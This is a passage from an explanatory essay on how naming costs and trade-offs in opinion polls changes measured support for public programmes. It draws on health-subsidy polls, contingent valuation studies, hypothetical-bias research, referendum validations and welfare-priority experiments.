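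We don't know whether Caplan's prediction was right. In the 1990 comparison, the one-sided warning made no visible difference to support for health and education. But Caplan did not test a symmetrical reminder, which could work differently by making cuts more attractive.

### Health insurance subsidies, 2025 to 2026

KFF used a similar method on a policy that Congress was about to decide. In 2021, Congress increased the tax credits that help people pay for insurance bought on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, and the increase was due to expire at the end of 2025. In a June 2025 poll of 1,321 adults, KFF (2025) found that 77% wanted Congress to extend it and 22% wanted it to expire.

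Supporters then heard that an extension would require significant federal spending and increase the deficit, and overall support fell to 58%. Opponents heard that letting the credits expire would make insurance unaffordable for many people and leave about 4 million more uninsured, which raised support to 84%.

The cost argument changed the minds of about a quarter of supporters (19 out of 77), while the argument about lost insurance changed the minds of about a third of opponents (7 out of 22). The cost argument moved support by more points, 19 compared with 7, because far more people heard it.

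The method also exaggerates both shifts. Suppose one person in ten gives a different answer when a pollster repeats a question, for no particular reason. If only supporters hear the question again, support falls by nearly 8 points even if the argument has no effect. The 2 points of opponents who would have switched the other way go uncounted. According to McCanne, a doctor who comments on health policy, KFF had also used this method in earlier polls on a national health plan, giving opponents arguments for it and supporters arguments against it. A split-sample experiment would avoid the problem by giving both arguments to people on both sides.

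The two arguments also differed in precision. Opponents heard a number, 4 million people, and supporters heard "significant federal spending". A September poll by KFF (2025) kept this imbalance. In it, 86% said they would be concerned to hear that 4 million people would lose their insurance, and 63% said they would be concerned to hear about significant federal spending "largely paid for by taxpayers". Some of that gap could come from the specific number, and some from people caring more about lost insurance than about spending.

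Opponents of the subsidies also criticized the polls. America's New Majority Project's *Plurality Prefer Phase-Out of Obamacare’s Enhanced Premium Tax Credits* objected that many of them left out the cost to taxpayers and the fact that the credits began as an emergency measure. The group's own poll found that a plurality wanted to phase out the credits. But it also asked voters whether the law needed changes if "emergency" credits were necessary, and that wording isn't neutral either.

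Support for extending the credits was 78% in September and still about three-quarters in a poll that ended in early November, according to SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2025). After Congress let the credits expire, KFF found that two-thirds of the public thought it had done the "wrong thing". That was a different question, asked after the event, but the result is about halfway between June's 77% with no cost mentioned and 58% after the deficit argument. Neither June figure was an especially good guide to opinion after a public fight that included a government shutdown.

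### What a fair trade-off question would need

A fair question first needs a cost estimate and its source. If a pollster says that the 50,000 nursery places cost each household £60 a year, respondents should know whether the figure comes from the finance ministry or from a group that opposes the places. When experts disagree about the cost, the pollster can give random groups different estimates, such as £40 and £80. If support is similar at both, the disagreement doesn't matter much for interpreting the poll.

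The pollster should also test several ways of paying for the policy. One group could hear that income tax would pay for the places, another that the government would borrow the money, and another that it would come from road repairs. The report should present all the results together, because the government will have to choose one method, and a poll that tests only the least popular one will underestimate the support the policy could get.

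Benefits need to be described as precisely as costs. A vague phrase like "better childcare" carries less weight than a specific figure like £60, just as "significant federal spending" carries less weight than 4 million people. The question could give the number of children the places would serve, 50,000, and the amount each family would save in fees. It should also describe what happens if the government does nothing, including any fee increases that parents already face.

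Respondents should be able to say that they don't know. In an October 2026 Axios-Ipsos poll on replacing private insurance with a government-run Medicare for All system, 43% were in favour, 24% were opposed and 32% were unsure, according to Common Dreams' *As Americans Face Affordability Crisis* (2026). Among those with an opinion, 64% were in favour, close to the 66% that KFF had found a few weeks earlier. When Gallup offered "don't know enough" as an answer in 2017, 61% chose it.

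All this makes the question long, and people on the phone may lose track of it. Pollsters can keep each version short by splitting the details between random groups, but this requires a larger sample. They would then publish a range of support instead of one number.

### Loaded prices and real limits

In his other post, Caplan separated an information effect, in which people learn something from the question, from a question-wording effect, in which the wording makes a familiar fact sound better or worse. He doubted that many people are unaware that government spending requires taxes, so he suspected that most falls in support after a mention of tax are due to wording.

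This is too hasty. One of his readers replied that people may prefer not to think about the tax until a question forces them to, and the experiments on opportunity cost neglect support that reply. A reminder can change a decision for good reasons without adding any information, so whether people already knew about a cost doesn't settle whether the question was loaded.

It does help explain the fall, though. In the 2019 poll, 77% already expected to pay more tax under a national health plan, so the tax claim could have been news to at most 23%. If supporters were as likely as everyone else to be unaware of it, unaware supporters made up about 13% of the public, too few to account for a 19-point fall. In the 2026 poll, by contrast, only 48% of the plan's supporters expected their own taxes to get worse. That is about 32% of all adults, close to the one-third who would favour a plan that raised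 taxes. The supporters who stayed may be mostly those who already expected to pay more, but we can't tell from the totals whether they are the same people.

More people were unaware of the loss of private insurance. In 2019, 55% of working-age adults with employer insurance thought they could keep it under the national plan, but most such proposals would replace it, so a question that names the loss corrects a mistake.

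A question that names a cost misleads when it exaggerates the cost, treats a disputed prediction as certain, or leaves out a saving that comes with the same policy. The finding that 26% would favour a health plan if it delayed treatment is misleading unless the plan would cause delays. The finding that 37% would favour it if it raised taxes is partly misleading, because the question didn't mention that premiums would end.

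A fall in support reflects a real limit when the cost is accurate and unavoidable, the question also states what people would get for it, and support stays low when the question is reworded. Americans' resistance to taxes on all incomes in Zacher's survey meets most of this test, because every bundle named a benefit and none with such a tax reached 50% support. General tax rises were also unpopular in Bremer and Bürgisser's balanced packages, where every tax rise made something else possible.

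The deficit argument in the subsidy poll named a real cost, since extending the credits would have cost federal money, but it gave no figure and only supporters heard it. Support among Republicans fell from 63% to 42%, and the method probably accounts for some of that 21-point drop. A majority of all adults still wanted the extension after this test, which was tilted towards lowering support, so the finding of majority support is fairly reliable.

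## Which answers come closer to what people do when the cost is real?

Wording experiments show how much answers change when a question mentions a cost, but not which answers are closer to what people would do if they had to pay. To find out, researchers compare survey answers with behavior such as real payments or votes that bind the government. Environmental economists have done much of this work, partly because their surveys can affect legal claims worth billions of dollars.

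### A vote at a stated price

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, one estimate put the direct loss from missed recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million. But people who would never go there also cared about the damage, and no market price measures how much. Alaska funded a survey that estimated Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Exxon saw the results and settled for roughly that amount, although the total included some $2 billion it spent on responding to the spill and restoring the area.

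The survey used contingent valuation, which puts a money value on a public good by asking people what they would pay or how they would vote at a stated price. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012), a defence of the method by one of the economists behind the Alaska survey, describes how to do it well. Researchers first describe a problem and the government's plan for solving it, in words that someone who did not finish high school can follow. The plan has to sound workable, because people who doubt it may vote no for that reason alone. The survey then states a price and a payment method, usually a tax or a utility bill, that nobody could avoid if the plan went ahead. Respondents vote for or against the plan. The researchers vary the price at random between respondents and ask follow-up questions to find out who did not accept the scenario. The Alaska questionnaire was 39 pages long, not counting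 the maps, photographs and cards.

The nursery programme can show how to convert votes into amounts of money. Suppose four random groups vote on the 50,000 places, with each group given a different yearly cost per household.

| Yearly cost per household | Vote yes |
|---|---|
| £20 | 80% |
| £60 | 60% |
| £120 | 35% |
| £240 | 10% |

Support passes 50% somewhere between £60 and £120. If it falls in a straight line, that happens at £84, so half of households would pay at least £84. To estimate the average, a cautious researcher counts each household at the highest price in the table that it would accept. The 20% who refuse to pay £20 count as zero, the next 20% as £20, and so on:

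0.20 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 120 + 0.10 × 240 = £73

This is a minimum, and the true average depends heavily on how much the keenest 10% would pay. If they would pay £1,000 each, the average rises to £149, and the votes don't rule that out. Guesses like this affect the average much more than they affect the share who would accept one realistic price. A cost-free question measures only support at a price of zero, which might be 90% here, and doesn't show how fast support falls as the price rises.

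### How much people overstate

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the payment is real. Researchers usually express it as a ratio. If one group says it would pay £27 on average and a similar group actually pays £20 on average, the ratio is 1.35.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. Many economists had believed that people overstate by a factor of two or three. Some comparisons produced very large ratios, which pull the average well above the median.

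Newer reviews cover more studies but don't provide one agreed estimate. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, drew on 131 studies and focused on which survey designs reduce the bias. Atozou and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and estimated the overstatement at a factor of about two. They also criticised earlier reviewers for arbitrarily removing extreme results, which can change the estimate a lot.

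In the nursery example, if everyone overstates by a factor of 1.35, real support at £60 equals stated support at £81, which is about 51%. If everyone overstates by a factor of two, it equals stated support at £120, which is 35%. So a reported majority of 60% could be a bare majority or a clear minority. A trade-off question that names a price can still exaggerate support, even after the price has lowered it.

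In *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, Ehmke, Lusk and List compared real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger. The gap between the two differed by place, and participants in Niger significantly understated what they would pay.

Carson doubts that we can learn much about good surveys from most of these experiments. Typically, researchers tell one group of students that they will have to pay and repeatedly tell another that their answers have no effect on anything. In a contingent valuation survey, by contrast, researchers try to convince people that the government may act on their answers and make them pay. Carson prefers to compare survey estimates with what people do outside the laboratory. For example, economists can estimate the value of a fishing site from how far people travel to reach it, or the value of clean air from house prices. In 616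 such comparisons that Carson and his co-authors collected, the survey estimates were on average 11% lower.

This is good evidence that surveys don't always overstate, but it has limits. It covers things people use, such as fishing sites, so it is weak evidence about places most respondents will never see, such as a remote coastline. Estimates from travel and house prices also have errors. Carson reports that published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers on both sides publish what they expected to find.

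### Reminding people of their budget

The Exxon Valdez case divided economists. Exxon held a conference on research it had sponsored for the case, and the overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. The United States Department of Commerce then set up a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, called the NOAA panel after the department's ocean and atmosphere agency. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" for assessing damage.

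One of the panel's conditions was that researchers should remind people that paying for the plan would leave them less money for other things, and that substitutes exist, such as other unspoiled coastlines. The opportunity cost reminders in the DVD experiment, which lowered the share of people willing to buy, were based on the same idea.

Tests of such reminders in valuation surveys have often paired them with "cheap talk", a script warning respondents that people tend to promise more than they would really pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined the results of many studies and found that the script reduces overstatement more when it comes with a reminder of budgets or substitutes, and that it works better for public goods. Their 2018 review found that asking people how certain they are of their answers also reduces overstatement.

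Reminding people of the cost doesn't always make their answers accurate. Before asking about landscape protection in 1996, interviewers in Switzerland told people that it was costly and that each person already paid about 50 francs a month in tax to support farming. Many of their answers were still very different from how they voted three months later.

### Checking surveys against votes in Zurich

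The Swiss survey asked 816 eligible voters in and around the Weinland, a rural region of the canton of Zurich, whether they would vote for a programme to preserve its landscape. Interviewers named a monthly tax increase and then raised or lowered it to find each person's limit. In September 1996, the canton held a real referendum on spending 10 million francs more a year on protecting nature and historic buildings, and 57% voted yes. Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, in *Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour*, later asked the survey respondents how they had voted and used each person's income to estimate how much extra tax the referendum would have cost that person.

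If someone had said they would pay 300 francs a year for the landscape, and the referendum would cost them 10 francs, the researchers predicted a yes vote.

| | Voted yes | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 28 |
| Average amount stated in the survey, francs a year | 535 | 330 |
| Average tax rise from the referendum, francs a year | 13 | 10 |
| Vote predicted correctly | 90 | 11 |

The survey answers predicted that 87% of the group would vote yes, and 77% did. Of the 28 people who voted no, 17 had told interviewers they would pay more than the referendum would cost them. A 10-point error is serious in a close vote, but it is much smaller than you would expect from the amounts of money. People's stated limits were around 40 times the tax they faced, so most would have voted yes even if they had exaggerated tenfold.

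Whether people named a sum above zero was more informative than the size of the sum. Among those who did, yes voters averaged 556 francs and no voters 520, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schläpfer and colleagues conclude that many people did not think seriously about their budgets, even after the reminder about taxes.

Some answers that researchers often discard were informative too. When people said they would pay nothing, interviewers asked why, and the researchers classed some as protesters, such as those who said that nobody can value a landscape in francs. Analysts commonly drop protesters because their zeros may not reflect what the landscape is worth to them. But five of the seven protesters in the voting sample had voted no. People who refused to name any amount also leaned towards no, so leaving these groups out makes the public look more supportive than it is.

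The comparison has several weaknesses. The survey described a local programme, while the referendum covered the whole canton and included old buildings. The researchers mailed their questions about the vote in 2001, almost five years after it took place. Fewer than three in ten of the people they could try to reach gave usable answers, and yes voters were heavily over-represented among those who did. Schläpfer and colleagues accept that the two proposals differed but doubt that this could explain so large a gap.

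### Closer matches in American towns

Surveys predicted votes better when their questions more closely matched the ballot question. In *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003) asked people in Corvallis, Oregon, how they would vote in an upcoming referendum on raising property taxes to improve the riverfront. They kept only respondents who, according to election records, went on to vote. The survey matched the referendum result, and the willingness-to-pay estimates from the two were not statistically different.

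This was a fairly easy test, since the referendum was already approaching. Carson notes that ordinary polls taken close to a vote usually predict it well, because people's information is unlikely to change before then. Johnston (2006), in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, ran a harder test by surveying people before anyone had scheduled or announced the referendum. The survey described the same public service with the same information as the later vote, and gave each person a single yes-or-no choice. Johnston found no statistical evidence of hypothetical bias.

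In another Corvallis referendum, on raising money for open space, the accuracy of a survey depended on how researchers counted undecided people. *Externally validating contingent valuation* (Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues, 2003) compares the survey with the vote. The election results implied that an average household was willing to pay $48.89. The survey gave $75.43 when the researchers left out undecided people, which is 54% too high, and $49.67 when they counted them as voting no, which is less than 2% too high.

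Carson says it is standard practice in contingent valuation to count "don't know" as "no", and these figures support doing so. But in the riverfront study, the survey matched the vote without that adjustment, and Vossler and Kerkvliet warned that making it might have been wrong. A pollster who sees a 9-point majority and 15% undecided can't tell whether to make the adjustment, and would do better to publish the result with and without it.

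All the surveys in Corvallis and Zurich attached a tax to the proposal, so we can't tell directly how far a cost-free question would have missed the vote. The European wording experiments on education and debt give a rough idea. Naming a cost in those surveys lowered support by 16 to 47 points, while the Zurich answers missed the vote by 10. If naming a cost lowered support nearly as much for landscapes and riverfronts, the cost-free answer would usually have been the worse predictor.

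### Does it matter whether people think the survey counts?

Carson and the economist Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that the important distinction is whether people think a survey might influence a decision. Suppose a household values the nursery places at £80 a year and the survey states a tax of £60. If the government might act on the results, a yes vote raises the chance of a programme that leaves the household £20 better off. For a household that values the places at £40, a yes vote raises the chance of losing £20. Both households do best by answering honestly, whatever everyone else says, just as they would in a binding referendum. In theory, this holds however small the chance of influence is, as long as it is above zero.

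The argument holds only if the government can make everyone pay for a programme that goes ahead, including people who voted against it. The question must also be a single yes-or-no vote on one proposal, and the answer must not affect what the government offers later. If nobody will act on the survey, the answers have no consequences, so people can say yes to look generous or no because the pollster irritates them.

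The condition about compulsory payment explains why people promise more to charities than they give. Someone who wants a nature reserve gains by saying they would donate, because this encourages the organisers to launch an appeal, and they can then let others pay. If the reserve were funded by a tax, they would have to pay too. By this reasoning, "Would you give 1% of your income?" is more likely to produce inflated answers than "Would you vote for a tax of 1%?", even though the sum is the same.

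Researchers had a chance to test the theory in 2010, when Middleborough, Massachusetts, was about to vote on a property tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and water supply protection. Supporters kept quiet to avoid stirring up opposition. For *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, Vossler and Watson (2012) surveyed registered voters with what looked like an advisory question on the same plan. In the first wave, before the local newspapers had covered the referendum, only 6% of respondents knew about it. The survey also asked how far people thought the results would influence policy. The results are in the study's slides, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*.

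| | Number of people | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| Everyone in the survey | 478 | 50.7% |
| Thought the survey might have some influence | 370 | 57.4% |
| Thought it would have none | 91 | 25.6% |

People who thought that nobody would take the survey into account were half as likely to support the plan as voters in general. This reverses the usual pattern, in which answers with no consequences are too generous. This group's estimated average willingness to pay was slightly below zero, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The other respondents were willing to pay an average of $26 to $28 a year, compared with an average tax increase of about $21.

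Vossler and Watson recommend relying on answers from people who thought the survey mattered. This made no clear difference for the town as a whole. The full survey was 3 points below the referendum result and this group was 4 points above it, and chance could explain either gap. The results did improve across the six voting precincts. The full survey was significantly too low in three of them, and this group was not significantly wrong in any, though its smaller sample also makes errors harder to detect.

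A more basic problem is that nobody assigned these beliefs at random. Residents who disliked the tax or distrusted the town government may have been more likely to say that it would ignore them. Removing them would then remove some genuine no votes. In a survey about water conservation in North Carolina, Whitehead and Cockerill similarly found that people's belief that their vote would count was related to how they voted.

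Experiments in which researchers control the message are stronger evidence. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a report on Penn and Hu's 2018 review, stressing to participants that their honest answers matter reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 95%. That figure is an average over very different studies, many of them unlike a public vote on taxes. Still, pollsters may be able to improve their surveys easily by telling respondents which official body will receive the results, provided that this is true.

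### When twice as much is worth the same

If people overstated every amount by the same factor, researchers could correct for hypothetical bias by dividing by that factor. It would be a more serious problem if the amount people say they would pay had little to do with how much they would get for it. In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people may have a sum in mind that they are willing to give to a good cause, such as the environment, and name that sum whatever the project.

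The best-known example is a survey in a shopping mall in which people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil. A person who offers £60 in each case values each bird a hundred times more in the first version than in the last. No government could use such answers to decide how many birds to protect. Similarly, if people offered £60 for 25,000 nursery places and £60 for 50,000, an official could conclude that the public wants nurseries but couldn't tell whether it wants the second 25,000 places.

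Hausman (2012), whose article *Contingent Valuation* shares a journal issue and main title with Carson's, lists this as one of three long-standing problems. The others are hypothetical bias and the gap between what people would pay for something and the much larger sum they would want to give it up. An OECD chapter on the method reports his view that respondents make up their answers on the spot, and that a government is better off with no figure than with one from such a survey. He wants these surveys to have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems, and would leave decisions to experts and the political process.

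Carson replies to the bird example that the survey also told people what share of the bird population would die. The shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", so respondents who thought about the species rather than individual birds had good reason to give similar answers. When another researcher repeated the study in a similar setting with 1% and 10% of the population, people were willing to pay significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

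Carson also lists 30 experiments in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger version of something and gave significantly different answers. The NOAA panel had asked for this kind of test in studies meant for court. In two large surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on an Australian conservation area, respondents said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger version. Carson rejects the general charge that answers don't vary with size.

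Carson is probably right that people don't always ignore quantity, but a list of successes doesn't show how often surveys fail. He says that answers often respond poorly to very small risks and to programmes that protect several things at once, such as a group of endangered species. Public spending programmes are often like that. Answers that do respond to quantity may also respond too little. If people would pay 10% more for a project ten times the size, their answers can pass a statistical test and still be useless for setting a budget. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) is part of a continuing dispute about how much of a response is adequate.

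There is no agreed standard because people can reasonably value the second half of a project less than the first. Some may also doubt that the government could deliver the larger version. Carson's example is that people might welcome a few more wolves but object to many more.

Both sides have had a stake in the outcome. Carson has worked for governments on damage claims, including the one against Exxon, and Hausman edited the volume from Exxon's conference. They disagree less about a yes-or-no vote at a stated tax than about a plan's total value in dollars. Most of Hausman's objections concern the money value that economists calculate from the answers. A pollster who reports that 53% would vote for a plan at $21 a year makes no claim about what twice the plan would be worth.

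Carson accepts that people will usually pay more for a project that comes first in a survey's list than for the same project further down. He argues that economic theory predicts this, because by the time people reach a later project they have already committed money to the earlier ones. If a government surveyed people separately about nurseries, roads and hospitals and then added up the amounts, the total would exceed what households would pay for all three together, because each project would have been first in its own list.

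### Real ballots that leave out the cost

Not every binding vote presents a trade-off, but some ballots state the tax clearly. In Middleborough, Massachusetts Election Statistics' *Summary of Question 5* stated in 2010 that the plan would add a 1% surcharge to voters' property tax. The town had rejected a similar plan in 2002, when Massachusetts Election Statistics' *Summary of Question 4* listed a 3% surcharge. The lower surcharge may well have helped, although eight years and a deliberately quiet campaign also separated the two votes.

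Ballot questions on protecting rivers and the land around them vary more in how much they say about money. *Gaining voter support for watershed protection* found that people were probably more likely to vote yes when the question was shorter, described the benefits vaguely and said less about how the government would raise the money. The wording effects that distort polls can therefore also affect binding decisions, and a poll that names the tax could underestimate support in a vote whose ballot doesn't.

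In 2021 Swiss voters rejected a revised CO2 law that included higher charges on fuel and flights. In 2024 they approved a thirteenth monthly pension payment before the country had settled how to finance it. Voters in Washington State rejected carbon pricing measures in 2016 and 2018. These votes fit the pattern in the surveys, but pensions and carbon taxes differ in too many other ways for them to show that naming the cost explains the results.

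The pension vote was as binding as the others, but politicians could learn little from a yes about which tax or contribution people would accept. To predict a vote like that, a pollster should copy the ballot paper, including what it leaves out, but has to name a specific tax or contribution to find out whether the public would accept paying it.

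## Do cost-free answers still show which programmes people rank higher?

Cost-free questions may overstate support by about the same amount for every programme, in which case the percentages would be too high but the order would be right. If 88% of people want more spending on education and 73% want more on training for the unemployed, a government with money for only one of them would know to choose education, even if neither figure could predict a vote on a tax rise. This is the strongest argument for using cost-free answers. They are also cheap to collect, and because the General Social Survey has used much the same questions since 1973, researchers can follow American opinion across decades.

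### Level, order and exchange rate

The level of support for a programme is the share of people who want it. The order of programmes is their ranking by support. The exchange rate between two programmes is how much of one a person would give up for one more unit of the other, such as the miles of road repairs they would give up for 1,000 more nursery places.

Naming a cost usually lowers support for a programme, but it changes the ranking only if some programmes lose more support than others. These invented figures show the same four programmes with two different sets of prices.

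| Programme | No cost named | Each costs a household £60 a year | Each has its own yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 85% | 60% | 30% at £300 |
| Nurseries | 75% | 50% | 35% at £100 |
| Roads | 60% | 35% | 40% at £45 |
| Museums | 45% | 20% | 44% at £2 |

If every programme costs £60, support for each falls by 25 points and the order stays the same. With separate prices, the order reverses because the hospital plan costs 150 times as much as the museum plan. This can happen without anyone valuing hospitals less. A cost-free question leaves out the price differences between programmes as well as the fact that each has a price.

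Even with costs set aside, the order of programmes by percentage support may not match people's priorities. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 want more spending on both hospitals and nurseries but care more about nurseries. Another 30 want more only for hospitals, and 10 want more for neither. A poll would show 90% support for hospitals and 60% for nurseries, yet most people would choose nurseries if only one could get more money.

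Popular programmes also tend to get similarly high levels of support. Brubaker reports that 91% of Americans were willing to pay higher taxes for creating jobs, 90% for education, 90% for fighting crime and 47% for welfare. Welfare ranks well below education, but the figures for jobs, education and crime are too close to rank those three.

Neither set of prices in the table shows how much of one service people would give up to get more of another. The percentages count supporters without accounting for how much each person cares or how much of each service they would get, so support of 85% for hospitals and 75% for nurseries doesn't mean that people value hospitals slightly more than nurseries.

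### Six social programmes in three countries

In *Public opinion on welfare state recalibration in times of austerity*, Bremer and Bürgisser tested what happens to people's priorities when programmes compete for the same money. They surveyed 1,200 eligible voters in each of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in 2018. One randomly assigned group rated spending increases with no cost attached. Three others rated the same increases, each paired with a cut to another programme.

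| More spending on | No cost named | With a cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 88% | 61% (training for the unemployed), 55% (pensions), 44% (childcare) |
| Childcare | 75% | 46% (unemployment benefits), 40% (child benefits), less than that (pensions) |
| Training for the unemployed | 73% | Almost half (unemployment benefits), 38% (childcare), 32% (pensions) |

Education had the most support when the question named no cost, and it kept its lead when each programme came with the same sacrifice. When that sacrifice was pension cuts, 55% still supported more spending on education, compared with 32% for training. The cost-free answers don't reliably show whether people ranked childcare or training higher, because a 2-point difference in a group of about 900 people is too small.

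Which cut people opposed more depended on where the money went, though. When the extra money was for education, people objected more to cutting childcare than to cutting pensions. When it was for training, they objected more to cutting pensions. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce. People may see childcare and education as serving the same families, so that moving money from one to the other achieves little. Either way, a single ranking of programmes by popularity can't predict people's views on every trade-off between them.

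The 55% who accepted pension cuts for education are also hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that no exchange involving pensions has majority support. That share is about twice the 27% who accepted cuts "in other areas such as pensions" in the 2014 European survey. The countries and answer scales differed, and the people surveyed in 2018 had just made five choices between balanced packages, which may have made them more used to the idea of cutting one programme to pay for another.

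Those five choices made up a conjoint experiment used to rank six programmes at once. As in Bremer and Bürgisser's experiment on debt, each package had to balance, with as many spending rises as cuts. The table shows how each rise or cut affected the chance that people chose a package, compared with leaving that programme's budget unchanged.

| Programme | Spending rises | Spending falls |
|---|---|---|
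| Pensions | Almost 5 points higher | More than 7 points lower |
| Education | Almost 4 points higher | Almost 4 points lower |
| Childcare | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Child benefits | Lower | No clear effect |
| Training for the unemployed | 2.5 points lower | Higher |
| Unemployment benefits | About 7 points lower | No clear effect |

Pensions and education rank high, family policies come in the middle and labour market policies come last. For the three programmes that also had a cost-free question, the order is the same in both experiments, with education first, childcare second and training third. But the cost-free answers did not show how far apart the programmes were. Nearly three-quarters of people wanted more spending on training, yet adding it to a balanced package made the package less popular.

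The order changes when pensions are included. Bremer and Bürgisser cite Neimanns and colleagues, whose 2014 survey covered these three countries and five others, as showing that social investment is far more popular than older programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. A government relying on that result might put childcare and training ahead of pensions, but pensions ranked well ahead of both in the balanced packages. This comparison uses two surveys four years apart because nobody in the 2018 experiment rated pension spending on its own with no cost attached.

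Bremer and Bürgisser had expected this ranking because they thought people would favour programmes that many of them use or expect to use, and groups they consider deserving. Most people expect to retire, and few blame the elderly for being old, whereas many blame the unemployed for having no job.

Self-interest also affects which packages people choose. Retired people were 9.4 points more likely than others to choose a package that raised pensions, and 10.5 points less likely to choose one that cut them. Parents of young children were 4.9 points more likely than others to choose a package with more childcare. Having children or being in education made a difference of only about 1 to 2 points to opinions on education spending. So the ranking partly depends on how many people belong to each group, and it could change as a country ages. The ranking was similar in all three countries, although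 pensions mattered more to Italians than to Germans or Britons.

The experiment's packages left out health care, taxes and debt, so people who wanted to raise taxes to expand every programme couldn't say so. A rise in any programme counted as offsetting a cut in any other, although governments spend far more on pensions than on training. Because the packages never stated amounts, the 5 points for pensions and the 4 for education don't show how much of one people would give up for the other.

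### Disliking taxes while liking what they buy

Hadenius (1985) argued in *Citizens Strike a Balance*, using a Swedish survey, that people's views on taxes and spending need not contradict each other. If they did, rankings of programmes would be worth little. Most answers to general questions about taxes were negative, but when questions covered taxes and benefits together, people normally felt positive about both.

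The two answers can be consistent. Suppose a nurse pays 80,000 kronor a year in tax and values the services she gets at 100,000. She says taxes are too high when asked only about taxes, because she would prefer to pay 60,000 for the same services. She says she is happy with taxes and services as they are when asked about both, because she comes out 20,000 ahead. A question about taxes alone is the reverse of a cost-free question, because it mentions the cost but not the services.

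Hadenius also found that opinions differed greatly between kinds of tax, but not in the way predicted by the theory of fiscal illusion, which holds that people accept hidden taxes more readily. Swedes were no more discontented than in the 1960s, except about marginal tax, the rate on the next krona they earn. His results come from a high-tax country some forty years ago, and contentment with the whole bundle is weak evidence of which programme people would expand next.

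Hansen's *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (1998) examined how well Americans' views on taxes, spending and the deficit fit together. In 1995 he proposed questions on the subject to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of voter surveys. The ANES *1995 Pilot Study* had 486 respondents and 12 questions about trading off programmes, taxes and the deficit. Interviews ran from 3 August to 10 September 1995, according to the survey's entry in the ICPSR data archive, *American National Election Study*.

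Hansen assessed whether preferences were complete and consistent. In economics, a person's preferences are complete if they can rank any two options or call them equally good, so each "don't know" leaves them incomplete. Preferences are consistent if the comparisons don't contradict one another.

A pollster could check whether people's answers are consistent by asking a pair of opposite questions, such as whether they favour higher taxes to reduce the deficit and whether they favour a larger deficit to reduce taxes. People who say yes to both contradict themselves, those who say yes to only one want to move the budget in that direction, and those who say no to both want to leave it as it is.

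People can also contradict themselves by giving circular answers. They might prefer lower taxes to a lower deficit, a lower deficit to more spending, and more spending to lower taxes, which leaves them with no first choice. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers to these three questions are circular, so someone who answered by tossing a coin would look consistent three times out of four. A good test therefore needs more than three questions.

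Hansen concluded that public opinion was "remarkably well structured and overwhelmingly partial to the policy status quo". That structure counts against the idea that people just want something for nothing, but the preference for the status quo limits what a government can do with a cost-free ranking. If most people reject nearly every exchange, education could top the list even though most people would oppose raising taxes, borrowing more or cutting another programme to expand it.

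Consistent answers don't prove careful thought, however. Someone who rejects every trade-off never contradicts themselves, so a public that disliked change and ignored the details would still look consistent on paired questions. Consistent people may also be wrong about how much the government spends. And a sample of 486 has a margin of error of about 4 points on a single percentage, and a larger one for any subgroup.

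Hansen then asked what budget policy would result if different institutions combined the same public's preferences under their own voting rules. He found consistent differences between institutions, which he traced to the different ways they represent the public. So even if everyone gave complete and consistent answers, the resulting priorities would depend partly on how those answers were combined.

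### Turning "more" or "less" into an amount

Someone who answers "more" doesn't say how much more. Rubinfeld, Shapiro and Bergstrom (1982), in *Micro-Based Estimates of Demand Functions for Local School Expenditures*, estimated the amounts by combining such answers with people's incomes, their tax rates and what their local schools already spent. The 1980 working paper by Bergstrom, Rubinfeld and Shapiro sets out the method.

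Immediately after the November 1978 election, interviewers asked 2,001 people in Michigan whether state and local governments should spend more, less or about the same on the local public schools. They then asked anyone who said "more" whether they would still want the increase if their taxes had to rise to pay for it. The researchers recorded those who said no as wanting "about the same". Among homeowners, 25% wanted more, 58% about the same and 17% less.

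The next step was to work out each household's tax price, the extra tax it would pay if its school district spent one more dollar on each pupil. Suppose a district has 5,000 pupils, so an extra dollar for each costs $5,000. A family whose house makes up one ten-thousandth of the district's taxable property pays 50 cents of that. A neighbour whose house is worth twice as much pays a dollar for the same improvement.

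The researchers assumed that the spending per pupil each person wants, q, follows a formula:

ln q = β₀ + β₁ ln t + β₂ ln Y + other characteristics + ε

Here t is the tax price, Y is income after local taxes, and ε covers everything the survey didn't measure. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are elasticities, the percentage changes in the spending a person wants when the tax price or income rises by 1%.

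Hardly anyone would answer "about the same" if people said "more" whenever they wanted even a dollar more than the district spends, so the model includes a threshold, δ. If δ is 1.2 and the district spends $1,500 a pupil, people who want over $1,800 say "more", those who want under $1,250 say "less", and the rest say "about the same".

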